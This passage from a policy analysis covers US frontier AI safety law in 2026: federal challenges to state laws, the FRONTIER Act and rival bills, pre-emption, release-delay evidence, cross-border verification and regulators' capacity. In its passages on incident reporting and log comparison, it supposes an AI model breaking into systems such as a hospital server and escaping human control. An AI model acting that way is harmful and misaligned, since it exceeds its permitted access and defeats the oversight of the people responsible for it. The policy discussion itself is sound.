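That limits President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Baker Botts explains that the task force changes nothing until the Commerce Department refers a state law, the Justice Department sues, and a court blocks the law. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to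 Colorado AI law* (2026) reported in April that Commerce had missed its 11 March deadline for identifying onerous laws.

xAI sued on 9 April over Colorado's law against discrimination by algorithms. The Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the law forces companies to discriminate and so violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection (Barnes & Thornburg summarise the complaint). Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled. In August the department also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

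Neither law is about catastrophic risk, and the equal-protection argument would not work against a duty to isolate a test network. A challenger to SB 53 would more likely argue that compulsory safety statements violate free speech, or that California is regulating commerce across the whole country.

A White House letter may have helped stop Utah's HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. On 12 February the White House told the state senate's majority leader in the letter that the bill was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, went on to defeat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5% and plans to bring the bill back.

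Larger states have been harder to discourage. Illinois, for example, enacted its audit law seven months after the order. The Justice Department has since merged the litigation task force into a broader one on "super intelligence", which also coordinates criminal cases, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

### The bills in Congress

A federal statute would settle the question of authority. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call (2026)). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the pre-emption. Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft in July with the narrower FRONTIER Act.

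The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out two levels of outside checking. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and over $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. An earlier section recommended a similar division between auditing a plan and judging its adequacy.

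The bill also counts loss of control as a reportable incident without mentioning death or injury, so it would restore the early warning that New York gave up. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. A company that left a violation uncorrected for 60 days could be fined $60 million, compared with perhaps $1 million under SB 53.

The bill's weakest point is the verifier's test, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expected its model to cure several cancers could use the test to defend a frightening chance of disaster, because the bill has no upper limit on risk like the one British regulators apply to chemical plants.

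The July version would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor pre-emption" instead, under which stricter state laws would remain in force and weaker ones would be overridden. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

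With a federal floor, it can be hard to tell which law is stricter. Suppose federal law requires reports of every unauthorised access within seven days, while a state requires reports within 72 hours but only if somebody is hurt. The state's deadline is stricter, but the federal law covers more incidents. Congress could avoid years of litigation by requiring the laws to be compared one duty at a time, so that the developer meets the earlier deadline and the broader definition.

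Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that includes regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The draft would also override some state laws. Representative Pramila Jayapal's rival proposal would go much further, requiring AI companies to hold a federal charter and their executives to sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury. Her framework doesn't yet define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

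Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so they need at least four Republicans. Trump dislikes anything that might hinder the industry (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026), and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Congress is therefore quite likely to pass a weak law, or none, before 2029.

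### One national rule or several state rules

The case for a single national rule is strongest for catastrophic risk. A pandemic or a cyberattack doesn't stop at a state border, and a company trains one model for the whole country. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad pre-emption, told a December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade group CCIA, warned that states could define the same product differently and that this would hurt small companies most.

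Those costs are real for AI law in general but have so far been small for frontier law, because the three state laws share most of their wording and exempt small companies from the main duties. CCIA's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035 is weak evidence that frontier laws are costly. It covers state AI laws of every kind, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that it depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

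States argue that they act because Congress hasn't. They can also try different rules and show federal legislators what works, though this experiment is less useful now that New York has copied California. Fiefia objected to freezing state law, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to require safety testing and not to pre-empt state law (Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026)).

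The states have the better argument while no federal duty exists, because pre-emption without a replacement would leave only voluntary promises. Once Congress passes a duty at least as strict, most of the reason for separate state rules disappears. A federal statute should therefore displace each state duty only when the equivalent federal duty takes effect.

### Competition between companies and countries

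Companies warn that strict rules will drive them elsewhere or keep products out of the market. Moving a laboratory achieves little if the law applies wherever the company's customers are. New York's law covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so escaping it means giving up business there. The threat to move is more credible for a model that its developer never releases, because the company can train and use it in whichever state has the weakest law.

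The best evidence on withheld products is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared release dates in Europe with those in the United States and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation.

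The main cause of delayed releases in Europe was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. European users usually still had access to the best models. The worst case was a 71-day wait for the Claude 3 Opus web app, though European developers could use the model through its programming interface from the start. No public release was late in the first five months of 2026.

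So regulation can hold back releases, but the study provides little evidence about frontier safety law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, when the Commission couldn't yet impose fines. Companies' public explanations for delays are also imperfect evidence, since a company with an unfinished product may prefer to blame a regulator. Nor is a delay always harmful, since a safety law that never held back a release would probably have little effect.

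Opponents of state laws also warn that the United States will lose to China, yet the final RAISE Act may exempt some Chinese developers. The June text covered distilled models, partly to reach Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, according to Lapowsky's sources, but the amendment dropped that clause. The revenue test may also exempt Chinese companies that earn less than the threshold.

Open-weight models make this worry stronger. CEPS (2026), a Brussels research institute, argues that restraint by closed developers helps only until open models catch up, and most open models come from American and Chinese laboratories. A national law still protects people from that country's own developers in the meantime, but it isn't enough on its own.

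### Checking a rule across borders

Britain has chosen to seek international agreement first. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He will use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. He indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

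Most frontier developers are American, so a British law alone might not change how they train models. But three years of summit declarations produced no binding duty, and Britain's testing institute still depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. A short domestic bill could require developers to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. It wouldn't conflict with any likely international compact, and it would give Britain an example to show other governments.

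China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation. If it does, American companies will find it harder to argue that safety rules bind only one side. But the announcement is not yet law, and foreigners would have little way to know whether Chinese officials enforced any law that followed.

Rivals will trust a rule only if it concerns something both can observe. Arms inspectors can count missiles and weigh uranium. The nearest equivalent in AI is the supply of advanced chips, which limits how large a model a country can train, but chips are hard to track. In November the US Commerce Department restricted trade with Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply banned chips to China. If the US government has trouble tracing chips that an American company designed, two suspicious governments would struggle to agree on a count. Counting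 chips also can't show whether a test network is isolated.

Governments may find it easier to begin with unintended access, because a break-in leaves records on both the victim's and the developer's systems. If a model in California enters a hospital's server in Lyon, the hospital's logs and the developer's should match. Governments could agree on one definition, require the developer to notify the victim's government within 48 hours, and let investigators from both countries compare the logs. Inspectors could also test the barriers around a model without seeing its weights, which neither country would hand over. The main gap is a break-in that the victim doesn't notice and the developer hides.

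### Regulators' capacity

Even a strong law depends on officials who can recognise a weak safety case, and the people best able to do so can earn far more at the companies they would supervise. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, recommends that governments hire AI experts at close to industry pay and treats this as a precondition for its other proposals.

New York's new office can charge large frontier developers for its full operating costs. Hiring 30 specialists at $600,000 each would cost $18 million a year, or $3 million for each of six developers, which the largest could easily afford. Civil service pay scales are a harder problem than funding, and a legislature would have to exempt these posts explicitly.

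Good staff also need technical access. The final RAISE Act gives the office summaries of companies' internal risk assessments, but no express right to test a model. It also dropped the attorney general's right to see a nearly unredacted safety plan on request. Thirty experts with only summaries might accomplish less than five who could log in and try to break a model's safeguards.

### Keeping a law up to date

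AI capability can change a great deal between the signing of a law and the date its first duty applies. That gap was about three months for California's SB 53 and will be a year for New York's RAISE Act. Illinois's audits start about 18 months after the governor signed the law. CEPS reports that AI agents went from solving 5% to 96% of Cybench, the set of hacking tasks mentioned earlier, in about two years.

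Some delay is justified. For example, Illinois needs auditors who mostly don't exist yet, whereas a company can disconnect a test network in days. The table compares four ways to shorten the delay or change a law afterwards.

| Remedy | What it speeds up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated rulemaking | Changes to details, without a new statute | The agency may lack the power, the staff or the nerve |
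| Automatic review date | Attention to outdated clauses | A review can end in a report that nobody acts on |
| Urgency clause | The starting date | Often needs a larger majority |
| Emergency power | Action against one immediate danger | Expires without changing the general rule |

Delegation is the most useful of these, but its limits depend on the statute's wording. New York's office can add reporting requirements, so it could perhaps require reports of break-ins that hurt nobody, but it can't restore the ban on releasing dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would give its regulator 180 days to write three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The regulator could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, which it may need to do as training methods improve and smaller models become dangerous. Congress should also state the agency's powers plainly,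 because federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024.

Review dates work better when doing nothing has consequences. From 2028, New York's office must recommend updates every year, but legislators may ignore them. Although a sunset clause forces a decision by ending the whole law on a fixed date, it favours the law's opponents, who only have to block renewal. It would be safer for a limit to tighten on schedule unless the legislature votes to keep it unchanged.

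In California, a bill with an urgency clause takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house. Sponsors may have to give up strong provisions to get those votes. That trade is worth making for a few simple precautions, but probably not for a long bill.

Emergency powers are for dangers that can't wait for rulemaking. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for another 90 after a full one. That total of 135 days is shorter than the 180 the bill allows for its first rules, so the secretary might have to renew the suspension while a permanent rule is being written. Requiring fresh evidence for renewal is a sensible protection against abuse, but that evidence could be hard to produce while the model is switched off.

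A law on unintended access could use a different remedy for delay in each part. An urgency clause could make the ban on live internet access during testing take effect immediately. The regulator would set the permitted rate of break-ins by rule, and a strict figure in the statute would apply if the regulator missed its deadline. Audits could wait until the state had licensed enough auditors, but no longer than a year.
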